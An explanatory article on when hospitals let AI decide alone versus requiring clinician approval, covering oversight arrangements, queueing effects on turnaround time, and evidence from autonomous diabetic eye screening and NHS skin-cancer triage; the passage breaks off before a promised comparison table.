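# Pure and partial reliance on AI in medical decisions: who decides, and how fast

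## Who has the final say, and where the time goes

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, identify patients who are getting worse, suggest drugs and set doses. Some of these uses involve *partial reliance*, in which the AI informs or recommends and a clinician decides. Others involve *pure reliance*, in which the AI's decision takes effect, within a defined domain, without a clinician approving it first.

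A woman comes to a walk-in clinic with a bladder infection. Software reviews her symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics, and picks a drug. If the clinic relies on the software partially, a physician sees its choice, and nothing happens until the physician signs a prescription for that drug or another one. If the clinic relies on it purely, the software sends the prescription to the pharmacy itself. The program could be identical in both cases, but they differ in who has the executive decision power, which is the authority to make a decision take effect, or "the final say" for short.

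The partial version closely follows an example in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains which advisory programs it regulates as medical devices. The pure version also needs a decision domain, which is the bounded set of patients, conditions and actions for which the AI may decide. For the bladder infection, that might be adult women who are not pregnant and have no fever, with a choice of three antibiotics.

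### Autonomous, assistive, substitutive

Most papers use the terms "autonomous" and "assistive" rather than "pure" and "partial" reliance, and some use "substitutive" in place of "autonomous". These terms do not exactly match the distinction of who decides.

The mismatch is easiest to see in billing. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes American physicians use to report their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into three classes. Assistive software presents clinically relevant data without drawing conclusions. Augmentative software turns the data into something new, such as a risk score. Autonomous software interprets the data independently and recommends or starts a course of action. Yet at Level I, the lowest of the three autonomous levels, a physician still has to implement or reject each recommendation. A product can therefore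 be labeled "autonomous" in its billing code even though the physician makes the whole decision, which is partial reliance. The code set had one AI code in 2021, and the AMA's editorial panel has since accepted 43, according to *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

In *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, the philosopher Rand Hirmiz (2024) starts from authority instead. She says a machine substitutes for a clinician when it can do the clinician's tasks and people have permanently transferred the clinician's authority, duties and accountability to it. A machine assists when it does tasks that the clinician delegates and the clinician keeps the greater authority and the greater share of the blame. A technology must meet every condition of a definition to qualify, so some arrangements fit neither definition. Her example is a law that requires clinicians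 to run each decision past an AI and proceed only if it approves, which lets the machine block the physician.

Her hardest case is an assistant that ends up replacing the person it assists. An anaesthesiologist first gets a chatbot that takes the patient's history and explains the risks, then a program that drafts the anaesthetic plan, a monitor that raises an alert when blood pressure drops, a pump that gives the drug in response to the drop, and finally a program that prescribes for the days after surgery. Each tool is assistive and saves the anaesthesiologist some work, but together they do the anaesthesiologist's job. A single machine can also become a substitute through a series of upgrades, even if no single upgrade makes it one.

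Hirmiz answers that substitution is "a social and organizational matter", not one settled by any feature of the machines. The machines substitute for the anaesthesiologist only once the hospital gives them the duties, the authority and the responsibility. Until then, they assist. This seems right, and it means that a hospital that wants to know whether it relies on an AI purely or partially has to look at its own rules about who signs what, rather than at the product's specifications.

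### From advice to escalation

The table lists five kinds of those rules, ordered by how much the AI can do before a clinician steps in.

| Form | How the decision takes effect | Who can stop it | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The clinician decides and writes the order | The clinician, by ignoring the advice | Partial |
| Review before action | The clinician approves the AI's decision | The clinician, by rejecting it or doing nothing | Partial |
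| Veto | The AI's decision goes through when the time for objecting runs out | A clinician who objects in time | Pure |
| Review after action | The AI's decision goes through at once | Nobody beforehand; a clinician may correct it later | Pure |
| Escalation only | The AI's decision goes through at once, in the cases it keeps | Nobody, in those cases; a clinician decides the others | Pure for the cases the AI keeps |

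An AI may propose a diagnosis or only highlight features of an image, and the physician may look at its output before or after forming an opinion. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public to imagine eye consultations that differed in these ways. On a seven-point scale, people trusted the decision less when the AI had proposed a diagnosis (5.00) than when it had only highlighted features (5.37). In a second experiment, this gap appeared when the physician looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the physician had assessed the images first. The participants were healthy people responding to imagined consultations, so the results don't show whether either kind of support improves diagnosis.

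Under review before action, a decision does not take effect if the physician is called away before approving it, whereas under a veto it goes ahead unless the physician stops it in time. A veto therefore belongs with pure reliance, although it is close to the border with partial reliance. At Level II of the AMA scheme, the software must leave a "reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action", for instance through an alert. The strength of this safeguard depends heavily on what counts as reasonable, because ten minutes may be enough for a physician to respond at noon but not at four in the morning.

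At the AMA's Level III, the software starts treatment by itself and continues unless a physician intervenes. A physician can therefore stop treatment while it is under way, and also reviews the results afterward, typically across several interventions. The older wording, in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, was blunter in requiring the physician's own "initiative to contest" what the AI does. Review after the software acts cannot prevent the first wrong dose, but it can protect the next patient, and sometimes the same patient if the harm is slow or reversible.

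The escalation-only form has its own weakness. Hirmiz discusses a proposal for AI that handles routine cases quickly and calls for human help when a case needs slow, careful thought. She worries that the AI also has to judge which cases those are, and may do so in a way nobody can inspect. A case that the software gets wrong with high confidence never reaches a clinician. Hospitals can guard against this by combining forms, for example by letting the AI escalate hard cases and having a physician check a sample of the rest.

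Even in the arrangements that give AI the most freedom, people choose the decision domain, the permitted actions and the threshold for passing a case on, and they can withdraw the permission. Hirmiz stresses that the machine's authority has to be granted to it. Pure reliance therefore still involves human decisions about patients, but people make them earlier and for every patient in the domain at once, so an error in the rules recurs until someone notices. Hirmiz rejects substitutive AI partly because it may leave no one to hold responsible for harm. Limiting the domain partly answers that objection, provided there is a record of who set the limits and who agreed to take responsibility for them.

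### Authority on paper and influence in practice

Partial reliance has a different weakness. A physician who approves every AI decision formally has the final say but may never exercise it, and counting how often the physician agrees with the AI is a poor way to find out. Suppose two radiologists each agree with the AI on 95 scans out of 100. Their records look the same even if one reads the scan and forms an opinion before opening the AI's result, while the other just opens the result and signs.

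Measuring an AI's influence on a physician requires a record of what the physician thought before seeing the AI's answer. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "influence" for cases where the output changes the user's mind or confidence. The paper applies its measures to four diagnostic studies, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence varied a good deal between studies. It was strongest in reading X-rays. In reading MRI scans, clinicians held to their first judgment so firmly that the AI had little chance to help. High agreement may therefore mean that the physician follows the AI, or simply that both got the easy cases right.

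Hirmiz still counts a radiologist who signs without looking as an assisted physician, because the radiologist chose to defer to the machine. This is a sensible way to decide who is accountable for the outcome, but it leaves open who made the decision in any substantial sense.

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), by ethicists at the University of Tübingen, gives three conditions for a physician to have a real final say. The physician needs enough information about the AI and its output, enough skill to work that output into a clinical decision, and the freedom to depart from it for good reason.

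*Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Düvel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven studies of physicians' views, gathered through interviews, workshops and surveys. In three, participants agreed that physicians should remain the final authority. In two, physicians feared legal trouble if they disagreed with the AI. A physician who expects to be sued for overruling the AI when it was right, but not for following it when it was wrong, has a reason to follow it even when they disagree. Only one of the seven studies recruited people with experience of medical AI, so these views are mostly expectations.

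Time is a further condition, and American regulation already takes it into account. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. Among other requirements, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis of a recommendation so that they need not "rely primarily" on it. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this test, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review and urgency strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart attack and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts such an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA keeps it under oversight. It remains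 unclear exactly when a decision becomes time-critical, as lawyers complain in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* contains an argument for limiting the physician's final say in some cases. Patients may make arbitrary choices about their own lives, but physicians have discretion over other people's treatment only because it serves those people. If something else serves them better, limiting that discretion can be legitimate. The Tübingen ethicists thought in March 2024 that AI tools were still too limited to justify this, but by their reasoning, the choice between pure and partial reliance depends on the evidence in each domain. That evidence has to cover delay as well as accuracy, since a patient waiting for a physician's approval is not yet getting treatment.

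### Where the minutes go

Turnaround time is the time from a request or a test to a decision someone can act on, including any waiting. It can include five steps. For a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung, *capture* is the CT scan, and *computation* is the software's analysis of the images. The scan then *waits* until a radiologist is free, the radiologist *reviews* it, and *action* follows when the report goes out and the treating physician can start a drug. Pure reliance removes the waiting and the review, while partial reliance keeps both but may change how long they last.

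A scan can wait much longer than it takes to read. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied CT scans for lung clots at an academic medical center. Before the center used any AI, during working hours, a scan that showed a clot got its first report an average of 68.9 minutes after the scan ended. Residents (physicians in training) took about 12 minutes to read such a scan, a rough estimate that the researchers inferred from the gaps between the cases residents closed. By these figures, the scan spent more than four-fifths of the time in a queue.

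Counterintuitively, cases can queue even when the physician reviewing them has time to spare. Suppose one physician reviews cases in the order they arrive. A review takes 5 minutes on average, so the physician can do 12 an hour. An average of 10 cases arrive each hour, which keeps the physician busy for 50 minutes. Cases arrive unevenly, though, and when several come together, a queue forms and the physician has only the 10 spare minutes in each hour to clear it.

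If arrivals are random, and review times vary randomly around their average in the same fashion, the arithmetic is short. Call the arrival rate λ (10 an hour) and the service rate μ (12 an hour). The physician is busy a fraction λ/μ of the time, here 5/6, and the average number of cases present, counting the one under review, works out at (5/6)/(1 − 5/6) = 5. A general rule of queueing theory, Little's law, gives the average time a case spends in the system as the average number present divided by the arrival rate. That is 5/10 of an hour, or 30 minutes. In general:

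mean time in the system = 1/(μ − λ)

Of those 30 minutes, 25 are spent waiting and 5 on review. The next table gives the result for three ways of using AI, and repeats the calculation for a quiet clinic where only 4 cases an hour arrive.

| Arrangement | Mean time, 10 cases an hour | Mean time, 4 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 5-minute reviews | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| AI advice lengthens review to 5.5 minutes | 66 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
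| AI advice shortens review to 4 minutes | 12 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| AI decides 40% of cases alone | 10 minutes for the rest | 6.3 minutes for the rest |

In the busy clinic, adding thirty seconds per case more than doubles the turnaround time, because it cuts the physician's spare time from ten minutes an hour to five. In the quiet clinic, it adds little more than a minute. Removing or shortening the human step therefore matters most where clinicians are close to capacity.

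In the last two rows, cutting a minute from each review saves 18 minutes, and handing 40% of the cases to the AI saves 20 minutes for the patients who still see the physician. The other patients get an answer as soon as the computation ends. So partial reliance can capture a good part of the gain in speed, if the advice does make reviews shorter. The reason they are shorter also matters, and we can't tell from the review time alone whether the AI gathered the relevant facts in one place or the physician stopped looking closely.

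Both review times are assumptions, chosen to show the effect in each direction. In all seven studies that Grosser and colleagues reviewed, participants expected AI to make work more efficient, and in three of them some participants also expected extra work from entering data and fixing errors. The formula also assumes one physician, first come first served, steady rates all day, and no interruptions. The 40% row further assumes that the cases the AI takes would have needed as much time as the others. If the AI escalates the hard cases, the physician's remaining reviews will take longer. If they average 6 minutes instead of 5, the mean time for those patients is 15 minutes. Checking the AI's decisions later also takes the physician's time, although nobody is waiting for it and the physician can do it during lulls.

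Thompson and colleagues found that the gaps between incoming exams fitted the assumed random pattern almost perfectly, while reading times for scans with clots fitted it less well. The one-physician queue is also the baseline in Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, an FDA analysis of software that reorders a radiologist's queue. The software moves suspicious scans to the front but decides nothing about the patient, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The analysis shows that this triage saves the most time in a busy, short-staffed department.

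The medical center with the lung scans later installed such software, and the results follow the same pattern. In working hours, when a new exam of any type arrived about every 2.2 minutes, the mean time to a first report for scans with clots fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, with an exam every 3.2 minutes, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that chance could explain. This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too, since the later period began around December 2019 and ran through the pandemic. The researchers also discarded nearly a third of the exams because the recorded times put the report before the end of the scan. Still, a queueing model based on the department's workload predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes outside them, close to those observed.

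Reordering also makes some patients wait longer. The manufacturer reported a sensitivity (the share of people with a clot whom the software flags) of 90.6%, so roughly one in ten patients with a clot would wait behind everyone the software had flagged, including the false alarms. The daytime gain depended on how many radiologists were on duty. The model assumed three, and with a fourth, the AI would have saved almost no time.

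## Diabetic eye screening without a physician reading the images

In the lung-scan study, a radiologist still read every image, and the software only changed the order. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the photographs or the result. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorized in any field of medicine.

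Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. People with diabetes need regular eye exams because the disease often has no early symptoms and treatment works best when it starts early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half keep to the recommended schedule. The exam usually requires a separate appointment with an eye specialist, which many patients never attend.

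### From the camera to the referral

The LumineticsCore exam takes place in a primary care office, during a visit the patient is already making. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. In the trial that led to the authorization, the operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

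One algorithm checks the photographs within seconds for focus, exposure, color and field of view. If they aren't good enough, the operator retakes them. After three failed attempts, the operator gives drops to widen the pupils, waits up to half an hour and can try three more times. In the trial, 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and 24% needed the drops.

A second algorithm makes the diagnosis. It has separate detectors for the kinds of damage eye doctors look for, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines their findings into a single answer for each patient about whether either eye has "more than mild" disease, meaning level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or macular edema, a swelling of the central retina. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy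 in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) lists three possible results, which appear within 60 seconds.

| Result | What follows | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|
| Disease present | Referral to an eye specialist | The specialist, who examines the patient and chooses any treatment |
| Disease not present | Another test in 12 months | Nobody until then |
| Insufficient image quality | Referral for an ordinary eye exam | The eye care provider |

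The software therefore decides whether a patient sees a specialist now or takes another test in a year. A specialist examines everyone it refers, so a false alarm cannot lead straight to laser treatment or an injection into the eye. Its decision is final only for the patients it does not refer, which makes this an escalation-only arrangement.

The decision domain is also limited to adults aged 22 and over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, according to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore®*, a page by the system's developer, which advises people with blurry vision or other symptoms to see an eye doctor right away. The software screens for only one disease. In the trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not refer six of them. Those results were correct by the software's own definition, but a specialist examining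 the same people might have noticed the enlarged cup, so replacing the specialist's exam has a drawback that the accuracy figures don't measure.

### Accuracy in the pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults at ten primary care sites in 2017. After the AI exam, certified photographers took stereoscopic photographs of each participant's eyes, covering more than twice the area that the software had seen, along with a scan that measures retinal thickness. Three experienced readers at a center in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the software's results. This is a demanding standard, because the readers had information that the software lacked. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test where the experts graded the same images it used.

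In the trial, 819 participants had usable results from both the software and the reference grading. Of the 198 with more than mild disease, the software found 173 and missed 25. Of the 621 others, it wrongly flagged 65. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7% in the trial's statistical model, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the team had discussed with the FDA. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, which includes values below the target, and the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

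Most of the cases the software missed were milder. It flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced form in which fragile new vessels grow, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight. It failed to get a usable image from 33 people. Ten of these had the disease, and in ordinary use they would get a referral anyway.

No ophthalmologist examined the participants in this trial, so it doesn't directly compare the software with a physician on the same eyes. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had an average sensitivity of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same severity scale. The developer paid for the trial, and the developer's founder, Michael Abràmoff, is the lead author. He is also an author of the two randomized trials that follow.

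### An exam at the same visit

Wolf and colleagues tested whether more patients complete an eye exam if they can have it during a clinic visit. Their ACCESS trial randomized 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes center in Baltimore. One group had a 5-to-10-minute AI exam at the visit. The other got a referral to an eye care provider, with a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered and a handout on how to arrange it. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months.

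The 100% is less surprising than it looks, since the patients were already in the building when they agreed to take part. The 22% is more informative, because these families had just heard a careful explanation and the researchers had expected about 60% of them to go. Earlier studies identified barriers including the time for another appointment and the journey to it, which an explanation doesn't remove.

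The software reported disease in 25 of the 81 patients in the AI group, and 16 of those 25 (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. About as many patients in the referral group saw one (18), but none of them turned out to have the disease.

But many of the positive results were wrong. A retina specialist who reviewed the AI group's photographs agreed with every negative result but put the software's specificity at only 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 people who tested positive had no disease that needed a referral. The patients' age may be part of the reason. Specificity was higher in people over 65 in the pivotal trial, and Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that the shinier inner surface of a younger retina can look like fatty deposits. The specialist checked all the images because the FDA had not authorized the system for anyone under 22, so ACCESS, strictly speaking,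 tested review after action. Researchers are now running a similar randomized trial in adults at two San Diego County clinics, according to Digital Watch's *Autonomous AI may improve diabetic eye screening in safety-net clinics*.

An immediate answer may also make a patient more likely to keep the next appointment. A trial in Rwanda by Mathenge and colleagues, using a different AI system, came closest to isolating this effect. The AI identified 275 people who needed a referral. Half of them got their results at once, and the others got theirs three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. Attendance was 51.5% among those told at once and 39.6% among those told later, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

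Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, combined the Rwandan trial, ACCESS and four non-randomized studies. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral appointment after AI screening (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rate the certainty of this evidence as low. Some clinics added reminder messages or phone calls when they introduced the AI, and the largest gains came where the clinic had previously referred everyone with diabetes to an eye doctor without screening them first. A human grader available during the visit could also give an immediate answer, as Leigh and colleagues point out, but the AI is available whenever the patient comes in.

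### Patients per specialist hour

In the second trial, patients had already reached the specialist's clinic. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) describes an eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, where patients come without appointments and demand far exceeds capacity. The researchers randomly assigned 105 clinic days to use the AI result or not. Eligible patients had the AI exam every day, but the result was used only on the AI days. On those days, patients with no sign of disease went home without seeing one of the three retina specialists.

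On AI days, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour, 40% more than the 1.14 on other days. The specialists themselves saw 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour on both kinds of day (858 patients in 763 hours on AI days and 920 in 819 hours on the others). The entire gain came from 331 patients, two-thirds of those who took part on AI days, whose visits ended with the software's result.

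Participants who reached the specialists were sicker on AI days, with an average severity score of 2.80, compared with 1.06 on other days. But the clinic didn't schedule more treatments. It averaged 0.61 a day on AI days and 0.70 on other days, a difference that could be due to chance. Over these four months, the software spared many healthy people a wait but didn't get more sick people treated. Measured against a human grader, it had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0%. As a precaution, the researchers asked patients it sent home to return in three months instead of twelve.

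### The wait after a positive result

LumineticsCore shortens the route to a diagnosis, but a patient who tests positive still has to get an appointment, travel to it, have a full exam and, if the disease is confirmed, wait for treatment. One of the six studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, by Liu and colleagues (2021), followed patients whom another autonomous system, EyeArt, had referred from a primary care clinic. Only 32.6% had seen an eye specialist after three months, and 55.4% after a year, even though staff phoned them to arrange the visit.

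Later reports from ordinary practice are similar. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Galindez, Wang and colleagues) reviewed the records of 225 patients who had the LumineticsCore exam at a New Orleans hospital. Of those with a positive result, 29.8% missed their scheduled eye appointment. At Johns Hopkins, patients received their result and referral on the same day. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared 393 people who came to the eye institute after an AI exam with 3,352 whom a primary care provider had referred. African Americans made up 64.9% of the first group and 44.4% of the second, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026). This is encouraging, because African Americans have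 been less likely to get yearly exams and more likely to arrive with severe disease. But the study counted only people who came, so it doesn't show what share of all referred patients they were, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

Patients with false positive results join the same queue as everyone else. The next table applies the pivotal trial's accuracy and the attendance rates from ACCESS to 1,000 adults with diabetes, of whom 100 have more than mild disease. This 10% rate is about half the rate among the pivotal trial's participants who were not selected for high blood sugar. It might suit a clinic that screens every year and has already found the older cases.

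| | Refer everyone | AI exam at the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients referred | 1,000 | 171 |
| Patients who attend | 220 | 109 |
| Attending patients with disease | 22 | 56 |

Of the 171 referrals, 84 are false positives. The AI route still reaches more than twice as many people with the disease, with half as many appointments. Adults may not behave like young people in Baltimore, and a clinic that used to get better attendance would gain less. Where there was no screening before, all 109 visits are additional work. An eye clinic with ten free appointments a week would need about 11 weeks to see these patients, and fewer than six if it had to see only the 56 with disease. The clinic also can't tell from a yes-or-no result which patients to see first, whereas EyeArt grades how severe the disease is.

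Poor photographs could add even more to the queue. In the pivotal trial, the software failed to get a usable result from only 4% of participants. In another of the six studies, Dow and colleagues used LumineticsCore without drops to widen the pupils. Skipping the drops saves up to half an hour at the screening visit, but 35% of the images were ungradable. If 35% of the 1,000 adults in the example had ungradable images and the clinic referred them all, referrals to the specialist would rise from 171 to about 460.

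Missed disease is hard to observe in practice because nobody routinely examines the patients whom the software clears. A miss may stay hidden until the next year's test, or until the patient's sight gets worse. In the example, about 830 people would get a negative result, and 13 of them would have the disease. Finding these misses requires a second reading of the images. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* compared a different algorithm, DAIRET, with an ophthalmologist's judgment and found no missed cases that needed referral. However, DAIRET produced many referrals, flagging one in three patients under 65 and half of those with type 1 diabetes. The study also relied on one ophthalmologist at one center, and some groups contained few people with the disease.

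### Who answers for a missed diagnosis

An ophthalmologist who reads an image and overlooks retinopathy can be held responsible. No physician reads the images that LumineticsCore analyzes, so the manufacturer takes on the liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as innovative but exceptional.

The AMA wants all developers of autonomous clinical systems to do the same. Under its current policy, reprinted in the proposed resolution *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), the developer is best placed to handle claims when the system fails or misdiagnoses a patient, and so "must accept this liability", for example by carrying insurance and writing the responsibility into its contracts with users.

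Who is responsible for an error can still be disputed. If the office forgets to send the referral, or tests a patient with blurred vision who should have gone straight to an eye doctor, the mistake looks like the clinic's. Responsibility is harder to assign when the system is working normally but misses the disease. With a sensitivity of 87%, the software will miss about one in eight people with the disease even when used correctly, and Digital Diagnostics warns that this can happen. The AMA's wording includes misdiagnosis, so it seems to hold the developer responsible for these cases too, but a court might still ask whether anyone was at fault. A contract between a developer and a clinic also doesn't necessarily decide whom the patient can sue.

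The AMA is also wary of autonomous systems in general. Its existing policy calls for a qualified human who can override the AI in medical decisions, "with few exceptions". According to the AMA's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, its delegates adopted the principle in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* adds that physicians must direct the use of these tools, which must fit into a physician-led team.

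LumineticsCore could arguably meet those last conditions. The FDA (2018) restricted its sale to physicians or on a physician's order, and a primary care physician can still refer a patient whom the software has cleared. The requirement for a qualified human is harder to meet, because the AMA defines this person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. Primary care physicians may not feel comfortable evaluating a retina, as Abràmoff and colleagues note, and that is why their patients need a referral. Unless eye screening counts as one of the exceptions, the clinic would have to find an eye specialist to take responsibility for each result, and patients could again have to wait for a specialist.

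## Skin cancer referrals with and without a dermatologist's second look

Having a specialist approve each AI result takes time but may catch mistakes. Skin cancer referrals in England allow a rough estimate of both effects, because National Health Service (NHS) hospitals have run the same software with and without that approval. The software, DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, analyzes images of moles and other skin lesions and can discharge patients whose lesions appear harmless.

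### From the GP to the discharge letter

A patient with a suspicious mole first sees a general practitioner (GP), who can refer them urgently to a dermatology service. The service should then diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. GPs referred more than 650,000 people this way in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them didn't get an answer in time, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.

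Dermatologists used to see all these patients face to face. Many services now begin with teledermatology, in which a dermatologist assesses photographs. DERM works within such a service. A trained assistant, nurse or photographer takes the images using a smartphone with a magnifying dermoscopic lens. DERM then labels each lesion as melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, one of three other suspicious or precancerous types, or benign. If a lesion has features of several types, DERM labels it as the most dangerous of them.

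DERM may discharge a patient only if it finds that the lesion is benign. An NHS dermatologist reviews the images of everyone else and decides what happens next. DERM is used only for adults, and not for lesions that are ulcerated, too big for the lens, hidden by hair or tattoos, under a nail, or on the palms, soles or genitals. In the company's data, about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible for DERM.

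With a *second read*, a form of review before action, a dermatologist checks every case that DERM would discharge. The dermatologist, usually a contractor of Skin Analytics, can see DERM's diagnosis and either agrees or passes the case to a dermatologist at the trust, the NHS body that runs the hospital. Without the second read, the discharge takes effect on DERM's result alone, an escalation-only arrangement like the one in eye screening.

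Removing the second read also changes who is responsible for a mistake. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a report by the consultancy Edge Health, advises that contracted dermatologists are responsible for their own decisions and that NHS trusts are responsible for theirs. Skin Analytics' insurance would cover decisions the AI makes without human review. At the time of the report, no legal dispute had yet tested this division of responsibility.

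### How the second read became optional

University Hospitals Birmingham was the first to use DERM, in 2020, and the early sites had a dermatologist check every case. By February 2024, NHS England accepted autonomous use if a product had either a British Class IIa or a European Class III certificate. DERM already had the British certificate, but most hospitals kept the dermatologist's check.

NICE's draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024) called for more research before the NHS used DERM at all. Skin Analytics' *Regulatory Certification* dates the announcement of DERM's European certificate to February 6, 2025. The certificate is for a Class III medical device, the highest-risk class, and covers clinical decisions about skin cancer without human oversight.

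NICE's final guidance, published on May 1, 2025, was more favorable than the draft and allows NHS services to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. Services must monitor its accuracy, and a health professional should review the results of people with black or brown skin. For other patients, NICE lists a professional's review among the safeguards to use "when necessary". NHS England advises new sites to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence" in how they run the system. NHS England also recommends getting patients' informed consent.

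Each trust decides for itself whether to end the second read, so there was no single national end date. West Middlesex University Hospital launched autonomous discharge in July 2025. In October 2026, all 18 trusts in the South East of England began a three-year rollout covering another 9 million people (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*).

### Company figures and independent ones

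Skin Analytics reports that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. The company expects the South East rollout to free 13,500 consultant hours a year, or 1,500 per million people. Edge Health, in its modelling for NHS England, estimated that autonomous use would free 628 hours per million. The two estimates may count different things, but the gap is a reason to treat the larger one cautiously.

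The high percentages for ruling out cancer are less impressive than they sound, because melanoma is rare among the lesions assessed. Edge Health analyzed 33,693 lesions from ten hospital pathways and found that when DERM did not diagnose melanoma, it was right 99.8% of the time. Only 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas, so a program that called every lesion harmless would have been right 97.5% of the time. The share of melanomas missed is a more useful measure. DERM labeled 40 of the 835 melanomas (4.8%) benign, and more than half of these 40 were at an early stage, confined to the top layer of the skin. In the two older studies that Edge Health used as its closest benchmark, dermatologists missed 13 of 47 melanomas.

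Studies that compared DERM with dermatologists give mixed results. In one that NICE reviewed, DERM detected 94% of cancers and teledermatology detected 97%. In another, DERM detected 96% and face-to-face dermatologists detected 93.8%. These differences could be due to chance, and neither study was designed to show that the methods are equally good. DERM raised many more false alarms than the face-to-face dermatologists, with a specificity of 45% compared with 77.4%.

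Two independent evaluations show what a dermatologist's second read adds. In a government-funded study, Unity Insights and the University of Surrey followed 9,649 patients at four NHS sites between February 2022 and April 2023. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a summary by a regional health research body, reports that second readers overturned 754 (36%) of DERM's proposed discharges. Trust dermatologists then discharged 307 of those patients. The second read found seven cancers among the 754, most of them low-risk basal cell carcinomas.

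The other evaluation comes from dermatologists in Salford. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) follows the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed there, from November 2024. Second readers checked 311 cases that DERM would have discharged and sent 80 of them to a clinic. Of those, 35 had biopsies and four had cancer (one squamous cell and three basal cell carcinomas). Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human check may be premature.

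The second readers were clearly not just approving whatever DERM proposed. They disagreed with it 26% of the time in Salford and between 40% and 50% of the time at the two hospitals studied in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023), a paper written partly by people who worked for Skin Analytics. The time a hospital gains by dropping the second read therefore depends partly on how cautious its readers were.

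### One thousand patients, both ways

The next table uses the rates from the four-site evaluation. If 754 cases were 36% of DERM's proposed discharges, DERM proposed about 2,094 discharges, or 217 per 1,000 patients (assuming the count covers all 9,649). For missed cancers, the table uses the 6% cancer rate and the NICE guidance's estimates that DERM detects 95% of cancers alone and about 98% with a second read.

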